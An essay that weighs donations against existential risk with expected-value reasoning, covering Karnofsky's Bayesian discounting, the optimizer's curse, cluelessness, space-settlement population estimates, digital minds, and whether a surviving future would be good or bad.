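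People who want to fund work on existential risk sometimes state how much they would pay for a given reduction. The post *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* (2021) tentatively suggests paying about $100 million for a project that lowers existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, if the estimate is resilient. That is a reduction of one in a million per million dollars. A funder's willingness to pay this much doesn't show that anyone can deliver the reduction at that price.

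With every estimate converted to one million dollars, and 250 lives as the benchmark, the range is enormous:

| Estimate | Risk reduction from $1 million | Break-even future population |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill: finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 360 trillion | 90 quadrillion |
| Tarsney: deliberately low figure | 1 in 50 trillion | 12.5 quadrillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill: health systems against pandemics | 1 in 550 billion | 140 trillion |
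| Lewis: extinction risk in general | 1 in 1 billion | 250 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill: AI | 1 in 100 million | 25 billion |
| 80,000 Hours: existential risk in general | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 billion |

Todd's figure is five million times Tarsney's. If Todd is right, and the catastrophes would kill everyone, the million dollars should go to prevention even if humanity has no future beyond the people now alive. On Tarsney's low figure, prevention is the better use of the money only if the future population is at least 125 times the cautious estimate.

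Some projects could achieve less per dollar than Tarsney's figure. The search for the remaining asteroids achieves about a seventh as much, and a badly chosen grant could achieve nothing. Tarsney compares his figure with Todd's and with a range of 6.4 × 10^-14 to 8 × 10^-10 drawn from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

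In the GiveWell post *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that it is a mistake for a donor to multiply the most plausible figure in the table by the future population and act on the result, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. One claim he disputes is that charities working against extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success would be enough. In a comment on the post, Toby Ord points out that this is an objection to using raw estimates, not to maximising expected value.

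Karnofsky explains the idea with beer ratings. At the time, the website BeerAdvocate ranked beers by adding ten imaginary reviews to each one, all with the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews would get 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would get 4.70. The second beer ranks higher despite its lower raw average, because three reviews are weak evidence that a beer is exceptional.

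An estimate of a charity's value is also a noisy measurement. Before looking at it, a donor has some idea of how much good projects of that kind do, which statisticians call a prior. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the two combine as follows:

**adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior SD² + estimate ÷ error SD²) ÷ (1 ÷ prior SD² + 1 ÷ error SD²)**

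SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The formula averages the prior and the estimate, giving less weight to the less certain number.

Suppose projects typically do one unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that a new project does 10 units, with an error of 1. The prior and the estimate are equally precise, so the adjusted value is halfway between them, at 5.5. Another analyst estimates that a different project does 1,000 units, with an error of 1,000. This estimate gets a millionth of the prior's weight, so the adjusted value is 1.001. A donor should therefore think the second project barely better than average, even though its estimate is a hundred times larger than the first.

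In Karnofsky's example, the prior has a mean of zero, and an estimate of X has an error of X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), so once X is above 1, larger estimates have lower adjusted values. He thinks this exposes the flaw in a common way of seeming cautious, which is to say that an estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless and divide it by 10,000. The result can still be huge if the original estimate is large enough. In Karnofsky's model, the discount has to grow faster than the estimate.

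Better evidence reduces the discount. With the same prior of 1, a single estimate of 10 with an error of 3 gives an adjusted value of 1.9. Nine independent estimates of that quality, averaging 10, raise it to 5.5. Karnofsky therefore puts more trust in conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Estimates of extinction risk offer little such support because they are based on one another. Lewis, for example, takes his 1% reduction from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, as Greaves and MacAskill do.

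Karnofsky doesn't want donors to run the formula on real charities. To choose a prior, they would need to know whether to compare a project with similar charities, with all health charities or with everything people do to help others, and nobody has good figures for any of these groups. He prefers to state an intuition openly and let others criticise it. He admits that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. That danger seems greater for extinction than for deworming, because nobody has ever been able to check their intuitions about extinction against a result.

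GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further, arguing that people should hesitate more over an action when the reasoning for it is shakier, even if the estimate already includes a Bayesian adjustment. This does depart from expected value, which treats two options with the same adjusted value alike. A donor could accept Karnofsky's formula but reject this extra hesitation on the grounds that it discounts for the same uncertainty twice.

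### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the project with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose ten projects each do exactly one unit of good per dollar, and analysts estimate each one honestly, with an error of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.5 on average, so a donor who picks that project will expect about 2.5 units per dollar and get 1. If the error is 10 instead, the highest estimate will average about 16, and the donor will still get 1. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even when each estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours projects whose errors happen to be positive.

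The optimizer's curse matters most when a donor compares solid estimates with shaky ones. Malaria estimates can't be far wrong, because so many trials constrain them. Estimates for preventing extinction can be wrong by a factor of a million, so some will look spectacular whatever the truth is. Bias can add to these honest errors. Karnofsky reports that the more closely GiveWell examines an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it tends to find.

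Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser both recommend that donors correct for the curse with a Bayesian adjustment, a solution Muehlhauser considers straightforward. The arithmetic is straightforward, but choosing the prior is harder. In the example of ten identical projects, a donor who knew they were identical would ignore the estimates and lose nothing, but a donor who wrongly believed this about ten very different projects would throw away good evidence.

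### How rare are outstanding projects?

Karnofsky's formula shrinks large claims so severely because it uses a normal distribution as its prior. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, a project that actually does 1,000 units of good is 999 standard deviations above the average. A donor with that prior has in effect ruled out such projects before seeing any evidence. Under a fat-tailed prior, extreme values are rare but not practically impossible, so large estimates shrink much less.

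Suppose that one project in 10,000 does 1,000 units of good per dollar and the rest do one. An evaluator always recognises the outstanding project but mistakes one in a hundred of the ordinary ones for it. Out of 10,000 projects, the evaluator will give about 101 the top rating, and one of them will deserve it. Those 101 projects do about 11 units of good per dollar on average, so an estimate of 1,000 should be cut by almost 99%. A top-rated project is still expected to do about eleven times as much good per dollar as an ordinary one, whereas with the normal prior the corrected estimate was 1.001 units.

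Ord takes this side in his comments on Karnofsky's post. He agrees that donors should adjust their estimates, but says the right prior for claims about enormous stakes is neither normal nor log-normal. A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve, already makes large values much more common than a normal prior does, and Karnofsky thinks his analysis can be extended to it.

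Smallpox eradication is some historical evidence for fat tails. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that it cost roughly $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars and probably saved millions of lives, which is less than $1,000 a life. That is only several times better than today's malaria programmes, so we can infer little from it about whether anything is a million times better.

How much this matters depends on the size of the claimed advantage. On the main estimate of the future population, the pandemic programme does about seven billion times as much good as bednets. If that estimate is either right or worthless, prevention still does more good unless the chance that the estimate is right is below one in seven billion. On the cautious estimate, the same programme does less good than bednets even before any adjustment, while AI work does 4,000 times as much. A correction as large as the one in the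 fat-tailed example would still leave AI work doing more than 40 times as much good as bednets, but Karnofsky's normal prior could remove the whole advantage.

Greaves and MacAskill have a different answer to unreliable estimates. If nobody knows which projects work, a donor can fund research to find out, or invest the money until someone finds a project clearly worth funding. They argue that the case for prevention therefore fails only if no useful project exists now and research is almost certain never to find one. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks good opportunities are merely hard to identify, but it is weaker if research can't reduce the uncertainty. Months of structured debate among forecasters have so far done little to narrow the disagreement about the risks themselves. The argument also depends on later donors acting on the findings.

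### Cluelessness

Karnofsky's adjustment makes a benefit smaller, but in most of these examples the project still does some good. A more radical worry is that nobody can tell whether a given action makes the distant future better or worse. Philosophers call this cluelessness. Tarsney traces the idea to G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that our causal knowledge is "utterly insufficient" to predict how the effects of two actions will differ beyond a fairly short time.

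Evidence on forecasting partly supports this worry. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell to only somewhat better than chance about five years ahead. Nobody has a set of forecasts that could be used to measure accuracy over more than a century.

Some cluelessness about long-run effects does not weaken the argument. Saving a child from malaria changes whom other people meet and when they have children, and after a few centuries nearly everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have been born. Those effects are enormous, but there is no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so they cancel out in expectation.

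The effect of a donation is harder to judge when the donor has reasons to think it could lower the odds of catastrophe, reasons to think it could raise them, and no way to weigh the two. Research on how engineered viruses spread could help governments prepare but also help an attacker. Work that makes AI systems easier to control could prevent a disaster, but it could also make those systems more profitable and bring dangerous ones sooner.

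Suppose a donor thinks that a million-dollar grant might lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion or raise it by one in 20 billion. On the cautious estimate of the future population, the grant would save an expected 10,000 lives in the first case and lose an expected 5,000 in the second. If the donor gives the two possibilities equal weight, the expected gain is 2,500 lives, ten times the benchmark. But a donor who sees no grounds for any particular weights can't calculate an expected gain. Whether cluelessness defeats the argument therefore depends largely on whether a rational person must always settle on a precise probability. Tarsney explicitly assumes so throughout his paper.

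Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper lists five versions of the objection that they consider: the harmless kind, where the effects cancel out; the knowledge that there are possibilities nobody has thought of; the arbitrariness of any exact probability; the use of ranges in place of exact probabilities; and a dislike of unknown odds. They conclude that none of the five undermines their case. This is most convincing for the effects that cancel out and least convincing for ranges like the one in the example, where the donor's conclusion depends on the rule used to handle the range.

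Cluelessness doesn't automatically favour malaria prevention, because saving children also affects the distant future in ways that nobody can foresee. A donor who counts every effect may be unsure about both options. Only a donor who sets distant effects aside can clearly choose the 250 lives, and that donor needs a reason to ignore effects that could be so large.

The effects of most actions fade or get lost among other causes, but preventing extinction is likely to have a lasting effect because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again after dying out. Greaves and MacAskill call extinction and survival "persistent states" for this reason. But this doesn't help a donor work out whether a grant makes extinction less likely.

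Tarsney thinks that ignorance is a much bigger obstacle than lack of power. He imagines a person with ordinary abilities who knows the chance of every outcome of every action. That person could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Real donors know far less, and how much less varies by cause. It is hard to see how finding an asteroid would make extinction more likely, but the search for the remaining ones has the smallest effect per dollar in the table. AI work has one of the largest effects, but it is much harder to be sure that a particular grant reduces the risk.

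## How many future lives depend on settling space

Greaves and MacAskill estimate a future population of 100 trillion if humanity stays on Earth. Their main estimate is ten billion times that, because it allows for space settlement and for conscious minds that run on computers.

### Bostrom's estimates

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom asked how many lives humanity loses for each moment it puts off settling space. He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, which has about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10^10 people, slightly more than Earth does now, then

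**10^13 stars × 10^10 people per star = 10^23 people alive at once**

If each person lives for a century (about 3 × 10^9 seconds), every second of delay means about 3 × 10^13 fewer lives. Bostrom's published figure is "over 10^13", which is more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

His second calculation replaces biological people with simulated minds, on the assumption that a computer running an accurate enough copy of a human brain would have human experiences. He estimates that a brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second, and that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42. This gives

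**10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second ÷ 10^17 per mind = 10^38 minds at once**

A century of delay then costs 10^38 lives. That is about 3 × 10^28 a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour settling space as fast as possible. Suppose a settled civilisation would last a billion years at a constant size. If it started ten million years late, 1% of its lives would never be lived. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would save the same number in expectation. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The delays people can actually cause are more like years or decades. If the civilisation would last a billion years, a ten-year delay is worth accepting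 for any risk reduction greater than one in 100 million.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity's existence at each moment as a curve, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay removes a thin strip of that area, while extinction removes everything after the date it happens.

Bostrom thinks some people who aren't utilitarians should also accept his conclusion. Welfare could include friendship, achievement or beauty as well as happiness. But his argument requires that one person's welfare not count for less because many other people exist or because it comes later. He thinks the conclusion still holds if both conditions are relaxed somewhat, as long as a significant part of what matters keeps adding up as the population grows.

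### Newberry's scenarios

Bostrom calculated how many people there could be, which is different from how many to expect. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how long humanity would last in several possible futures and how many people would live in each century. Greaves and MacAskill use six of his scenarios:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
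|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The first row combines a population of 11 billion with a lifespan of one million years, which is typical of a mammal species. For the Solar System, Newberry assumes that energy limits the population. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so he multiplies Earth's population by two billion. He uses a duration of about 2.5 billion years, roughly halfway between one million years and the five billion years that the Sun will keep shining as it does now. For the digital rows, he assumes that 1% of the available sunlight powers minds that each use about 20 watts, as a human brain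 does.

The biological Milky Way row seems to contain a mistake. Newberry says he multiplied the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 10^11. That gives 10^30 lives per century, but he reports 10^25. His total of 10^36 is therefore about 100,000 times too low by his own reasoning, and correcting it would further strengthen the case for settlement. His digital figure of 10^34 does follow from the same method.

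### Why the largest scenario dominates

The expected population is a weighted average, to which a 0.01% chance of a biologically settled Milky Way contributes

**0.0001 × 10^36 = 10^32 lives**

Assigning the remaining 99.99% probability to a settled Solar System adds about 10^27 lives, a hundred-thousandth as much. Assigning it to extinction next year adds almost nothing, so the total is about 10^32 either way. But someone who also gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to a Milky Way full of digital minds must add 10^33 lives, about ten times everything else combined.

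Pessimism therefore has surprisingly little effect on the expected population. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of having no future at all only halves it. By contrast, if someone expects ten billion people a century for a million years, allowing a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years raises the expected population about a hundredfold.

Their estimates require very little confidence in settlement. The low one, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of a biologically settled Solar System and no chance of anything larger. A one-in-1,000 chance of the same settlement would be enough for the main estimate of 10^24. They ask readers whether looking into the future and finding that civilisation had spread across many solar systems would be as surprising as winning the lottery.

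Newberry also describes an "extremely conservative reader" who puts the chance of settling the Solar System at one in 10,000, rules out settling anything beyond it and expects almost no digital minds. These inputs give an expected population of about 10^23, which is still a billion times the Earth-only estimate. Newberry reports 10^28, but that can't be right, because an average can't exceed the largest scenario in it, which here is about 10^27.

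### When the choice depends on settlement

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, if humanity never leaves Earth, AI work still does more expected good than malaria medicine, but strengthening health systems against pandemics and searching for the remaining large asteroids do not.

The health systems break even if the expected number of future lives is 40 trillion higher than Earth alone would provide. A one-in-25-trillion chance of settling the Solar System would add that many. The asteroid search breaks even at about 90 quadrillion additional lives, which requires a chance of about one in 11 billion.

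If expected value decides, a donor who is certain that humanity will stay on Earth should therefore choose malaria medicine over either programme. But if the donor thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will settle the Solar System, either programme is the better choice.

The argument depends on settlements that grow far larger than Earth's population. A Martian city of one million people that lasted a million years would add ten billion lives, a ten-thousandth of the Earth-only estimate. Evidence that people could live on Mars therefore supports only the first step of the argument.

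### Whether anyone could reach the stars

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that humanity could send probes to other galaxies, and that a civilisation able to do so could also settle its own galaxy. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses local material to build copies of itself and anything else needed. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, which they think is reasonable because an acorn can weigh one gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They also consider a 500-ton replicator based on a 1980 design.

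Launchers in the Solar System would accelerate the probes, which would need fuel only to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a 35-tonne probe with a fission rocket could travel at half the speed of light, a 15-tonne probe with a fusion rocket at 80%, and a five-kilogram probe with an antimatter rocket at 99%.

The power would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from Mercury. Automated machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy to mine material for more collectors, which would power faster mining. Each round would take five years. Growth would be slow at first, but the machines would have used up Mercury after 31 years. Launching probes to every reachable galaxy would then take at most six hours. With 500-ton replicators, the launches would take up to about 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the billions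 of years available.

The arithmetic assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform. A sceptic can reject the conclusion by doubting either assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable part of the design. If there were ten times as much large dust between the galaxies, it would be hard to send probes beyond the Milky Way's nearest neighbours.

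For shorter trips, recent studies suggest that dust is manageable. According to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026), about one centimetre of graphite or quartz should protect a spacecraft from all but the largest grains, one of which could still destroy it. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) cites an estimate that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a fast probe on its way to the nearest star. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) reports that shielding adds comparatively little mass to well-designed probes travelling below about 20% of light speed.

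A civilization could settle the galaxy at far below the speed of light. Karnofsky's *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* estimates that expansion to the edge of the Milky Way would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, or about 0.01% of the ten trillion years in the Milky Way scenarios. But at low speeds, the equipment has to last for a very long time. Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) puts the journey to the nearest star at about 100,000 years at the speed of the New Horizons probe. A fusion rocket of the kind studied in the 1970s could in theory reach 12% of light speed and make the same journey in about 35 years.

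None of this shows how hard a replicator would be to build. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how long such AI would need to develop particular technologies, including self-replicating interstellar probes. It defends calculations like Armstrong and Sandberg's by pointing to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples from the successes. A list of engineering proposals that looked sound on paper and failed would be more useful for setting a probability, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

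### Whether a settlement could survive without Earth

A base that depends on deliveries from Earth will fail when the deliveries stop. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) sets two requirements for a self-sustaining population: people must be able to have healthy children who grow up and have children of their own, and the settlement must replace its equipment and supplies without essential imports. The first requirement is untested because no one has yet been born away from Earth. A network of settlements could meet the second together.

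Making another planet like Earth would take an enormous amount of energy. *Terraforming Mars* (2026) calculates that producing each kilopascal of oxygen pressure on Mars from water would take at least 5.8 × 10^23 joules. Matching the oxygen in Earth's air would require about 21 kilopascals, and therefore at least 1.2 × 10^25 joules, roughly 20,000 years of the world's present energy use. Energy is only one of several requirements, and failing to meet any of them would stop the project.

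Newberry's scenarios avoid this problem because he expects most settlers to live in artificial habitats in open space, which take less energy to build than structures on planets. But if all of Mercury's material were divided equally among his population of 20 quintillion, each person would get only about 16 tonnes for a home, farmland, air and protection from radiation. That looks far too little, so builders would have to take apart larger planets as well, or the population would have to be smaller. Even a population a million times smaller would bring the total to 10^21 lives, ten million times the Earth-only estimate.

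Settling space would be easier for machines than for people. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that machine industry in space would not need Earth-like conditions and could reduce its dependence on Earth in stages, with high-precision parts among the last to be made in space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that probes could spread without copying themselves perfectly, by making some parts, carrying spares and repairing one another. Neither process requires people to leave Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) cites propulsion and life support as reasons to doubt that human crews will ever travel between stars, and considers machine travellers more plausible.

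This makes expansion more likely without necessarily adding any lives. On the total view, a galaxy full of mines, factories and probes has no value unless someone in it is conscious or the machines build places for people to live.

### Whether anyone would want to

Corbet argues that no civilisation is likely to settle much of the galaxy, even with robots. He looks for the least dramatic explanation for why we see no sign of aliens. He thinks technology reaches a ceiling not far above our own. After visiting many similar stars and finding little new, a civilisation would decide that more knowledge isn't worth the danger of releasing vast numbers of intelligent machines.

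His evidence for a ceiling includes less disruptive scientific papers and patents, slower improvement in computer chips, and a decline in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. These trends are weak evidence about the next million years, and they reflect research done by people. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI systems will soon improve fast enough to far surpass today's human experts. A ceiling set by physics would limit AI systems too, but nobody has shown that it is too low for space settlement.

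Armstrong and Sandberg object to any explanation that depends on everyone sharing the same motives. If probes are cheap, a single religious movement, group of exiles or society of space enthusiasts could start the expansion. Even governments that don't want expansion might send probes to stop rivals from claiming the stars first. Corbet acknowledges that the weakest part of his theory may be that it needs every civilisation in the galaxy to hold back. His argument also concerns exploration for knowledge, but a group that wants more room or more descendants has reason to settle a star even if it is exactly like the last one.

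We have seen no sign of other civilisations, which is still some evidence that settling space is not easy. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, civilisations that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Either technological life is extremely rare, and humanity may have an empty universe to settle, or something usually prevents it from spreading, and humanity will probably meet the same obstacle. Nobody knows which explanation is right, so the absence of visible civilisations should lower our estimate of the probability of settlement without making it negligible.

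Even an expanding civilisation might leave much of the galaxy empty. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes models in which settlements die out after a time and new probes leave slowly, producing clusters of inhabited worlds separated by large unvisited regions.

Even if people reach a star, they may not fill the space around it. All of Newberry's scenarios assume that the population grows to the limit of available resources. But richer societies on Earth tend to have fewer children, and Greaves and MacAskill note that some researchers expect the world's population to shrink after 2100. People with a star's worth of energy might use it to live better rather than to have more children. This seems a better reason to doubt the largest estimates of biological lives than any doubt about rockets, though it applies less to digital minds, which could be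 copied in moments.

### Digital minds as a multiplier

In the Earth and Solar System scenarios, replacing biological people with digital minds raises the number of lives per century by a factor of 10,000. Greaves and MacAskill add that digital minds could survive long journeys more easily and live in many more environments. They rely on the view, common among leading theories of mind, that consciousness doesn't have to be biological.

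Newberry supports the possibility of digital people with surveys from the 2010s in which most AI researchers expected machines to match people at work within decades. But a machine can do a person's job without having any experiences, so progress in AI is poor evidence for digital consciousness. He accepts that digital people are less likely than human-level AI, and concludes only that their probability isn't negligible.

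The expected-value argument works even if digital minds are unlikely to be conscious. If a digitally settled Solar System has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing conscious minds, it adds 10^27 lives in expectation, as many as a biological settlement that is certain to happen.

Counting digital minds is a separate problem. In a discussion of *Nick Bostrom: how big is the cosmic endowment*, one commenter calls it risky to apply human standards of value to minds that could be copied, could live almost forever or might exist only as parts of a swarm. Suppose a computer runs a million identical copies of one happy mind. Two people could agree on every fact about the computer and still disagree about whether to count one life or a million. Bostrom's figure of 10^38 assumes that each simulation counts as a separate person.

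### How low the probability would have to be

Settlement stops dominating the expected population when it adds fewer lives than the 100 trillion expected on Earth. The required probability is 100 trillion divided by the number of lives in the settled future:

| Settled future | Total lives | Settlement dominates if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable planets in the Milky Way, a trillion lives each | 2.5 × 10^20 | 1 in 2.5 million |
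| Solar System | 10^27 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 1 in 10^22 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^45 | 1 in 10^31 |

The first row uses Greaves and MacAskill's count of 250 million rocky planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water. They say each could support trillions of lives, but the table uses only one trillion. This future needs no habitats in open space and no digital minds, and it is the only one in the table that ordinary scepticism might rule out. The probability has to cover every condition, including that settlers reach the planets, fill them and survive long enough.

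Ordinary doubts about settling the Solar System don't lower its probability enough to make its expected contribution to future lives smaller than Earth's. Suppose settlement has to overcome ten independent obstacles and has a one-in-ten chance with each. Its probability is then one in ten billion, but it still adds 1,000 times as many expected lives as Earth. It would take thirteen such obstacles to lower the probability to one in ten trillion, where settlement would add about as many expected lives as Earth. Someone who is 99.9% sure of an argument that settlement is impossible still has to allow a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong.

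The Doomsday Argument could do better because it makes larger futures less likely in proportion to their size. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10^14 people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the first 100 billion is one in 1,000. If 10^27 will, the chance is one in 10^16. Finding ourselves this early in history therefore favours the Earth-only future over a settled Solar System by ten trillion to one, which cancels the larger future's entire advantage in size.

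Newberry gives several replies to the Doomsday Argument. Philosophers still dispute whether people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. A rival principle holds that a person is more likely to exist if more people exist, and this effect exactly offsets the Doomsday Argument. The argument also doesn't produce a small expected population. It makes a future with ten times as many people ten times less likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of expected lives, and with no upper limit on size the total is infinite. This last reply is weaker if the universe can support only a finite number of people, because the total is then finite and may not be far above the Earth-only estimate.

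## Whether survival would bring a large and good future

Multiplying a risk reduction by 100 trillion lives assumes that those lives would be good. It also assumes that a humanity rescued from extinction would have the same prospects as one that never needed rescuing, and that nobody else would use the same planets and stars if we died out.

### When survival has negative value

Imagine that survival leads to one of two futures, each with 100 trillion lives. There is a 90% chance of the good one, in which each life is worth as much as the life of a child saved from malaria. There is a 10% chance of the bad one, in which each life is as bad as the other lives are good. Some people think suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. If it matters w times as much, the expected value of survival, in trillions of good lives, is

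**(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 100 × w) = 90 − 10w**

The last column applies this to the invented donation of $1 million that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion:

| Weight on suffering (w) | Expected value of survival | Expected value of the donation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 trillion lives | 8,000 lives |
| 4 | 50 trillion lives | 5,000 lives |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 trillion lives | −1,000 lives |

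Malaria medicine saves 250 lives for the same money, so it becomes the better choice once the weight passes 8.75. Above 9, donating to prevention does harm. The range between these weights, where prevention does some good but less than malaria medicine, is narrow and shrinks as the future population grows. A larger population multiplies both happiness and suffering, so settling space would make a good expectation better and a bad one worse.

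MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tentatively gives bad things such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness, to allow for moral uncertainty. That range includes the turning point in the example. But he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. The turning point also depends heavily on how likely the bad future is. If its chance is 1% instead of 10%, survival has positive expected value for any weight below 99.

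In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) judges space settlement by comparing the same two quantities, the ratio of good to bad that someone expects in the future and the rate at which they would trade one for the other. If the ratio is higher than the rate, they should focus on making sure there is a future, and if it is lower, on preventing suffering.

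To find the rate, he borrows a thought experiment from David Althaus. You can create a world in which x people live in a kind and intelligent utopia while 100 others suffer extremely. How large must x be before you would create it? Someone who answers 1,000 has a rate of ten to one. Someone who would refuse however large x was has no rate, because they think no amount of happiness makes up for suffering that bad. For them, any real chance of such suffering makes the expected value of survival negative.

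Gottlieb counts only beings capable of conscious experience, because nothing can go well or badly for other beings. A low chance that digital minds are conscious reduces their expected happiness and expected suffering by the same factor, so it lowers the stakes without changing whether the total is positive. It would be worse if digital minds were conscious and their owners believed they weren't.

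### The case that the future would be good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the fullest argument for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They first imagine today's world spreading through space unchanged. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where conditions probably make their lives worse than not existing. Wild animals are far more numerous, with at least 100 million insects and spiders for every person, and many die painfully soon after birth.

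The total depends on how much small animals count. In their model, the total is positive if each animal is weighted by its number of neurons, and negative if each is weighted by the square root of that number. Using the square root raises the weight of a creature with a millionth as many neurons as a person from a millionth of a person's weight to a thousandth. They conclude that extrapolating from the present doesn't settle whether the future would be good.

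Brauner and Grosse-Holz's stronger argument is that future people will probably put far more resources into deliberately creating happiness than into deliberately creating misery. People able to settle space will have great power to shape the world. They may want some of the things we would value after careful thought, and many things we would neither like nor dislike. They are much less likely to want exactly what we would hate, because few people want suffering for its own sake.

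But people have caused much of the world's suffering without wanting it. Factory farms exist because people want cheap meat. A future economy might run on conscious digital workers, or use simulated minds for experiments and entertainment. Gottlieb hopes technology will give people what they want without the suffering, as lab-grown meat might. He also points out that raising cows in a space colony would be impractical, but this is less reassuring about digital workers, because they would be useful there.

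Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that minds designed to be happy could produce far more happiness, for the same resources, than working minds produce suffering as a by-product. If they were 100 times as efficient, devoting 1% of resources to them would roughly offset the suffering from the other 99%. This allows for optimism even if most future people are indifferent, but nobody has evidence for either number. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also quote Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and doubts that kindness will have so much influence: "Human(e) values have only a mild degree of control in the present".

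Another hope is that our descendants will know more than we do and can decide not to settle space if it would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option has some value, but not much. In their invented example, either good or indifferent people control the future, and suffering may or may not deserve special weight. If all four combinations are equally likely, their figures give settlement an average value of −3.75. The option not to settle raises the average only to −1.25, because the indifferent people, who cause most of the harm, would not use it.

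Work to prevent extinction from pandemics or nuclear war also makes smaller catastrophes less likely. Survivors of those catastrophes might be more violent or rush to build dangerous technology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that avoiding this damage is worth half as much as avoiding extinction itself. They think this benefit helps make prevention positive on most views that judge actions by their consequences, and close to neutral for the people most focused on suffering.

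### Suffering and war in space

Gottlieb lists Tomasik, Émile Torres and Daniel Deudney among the writers who warn that settling space could have catastrophic results. People who give priority to reducing suffering object because settlement would greatly increase the number of beings who can suffer, and they think the happiness of others does little or nothing to make up for that suffering. On this view, even a future with a much better balance of good to bad than today's could be worse than an empty galaxy.

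Torres and Deudney emphasise the risk of conflict. They argue that settlers on different worlds would grow apart physically and culturally until they were like aliens to one another, and that no common government could keep the peace. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler that a government can't hold together if its messages take more than about three months to arrive. Mars is well within that range, but light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Deudney adds that the technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it.

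Gottlieb takes the danger of war seriously but doubts that settlement is always to blame. People may alter their bodies with machines whether or not they leave Earth, and bases across the Solar System would make it easier to stop natural asteroids. A war that killed most of the settlers would make the future smaller, which would lower the value of survival without making it negative. The value would be negative only if the wars left enormous numbers of people in lives worse than no life at all. Torres argues that settlement would cause suffering on that scale, which is a much stronger claim than saying settlement would be dangerous.

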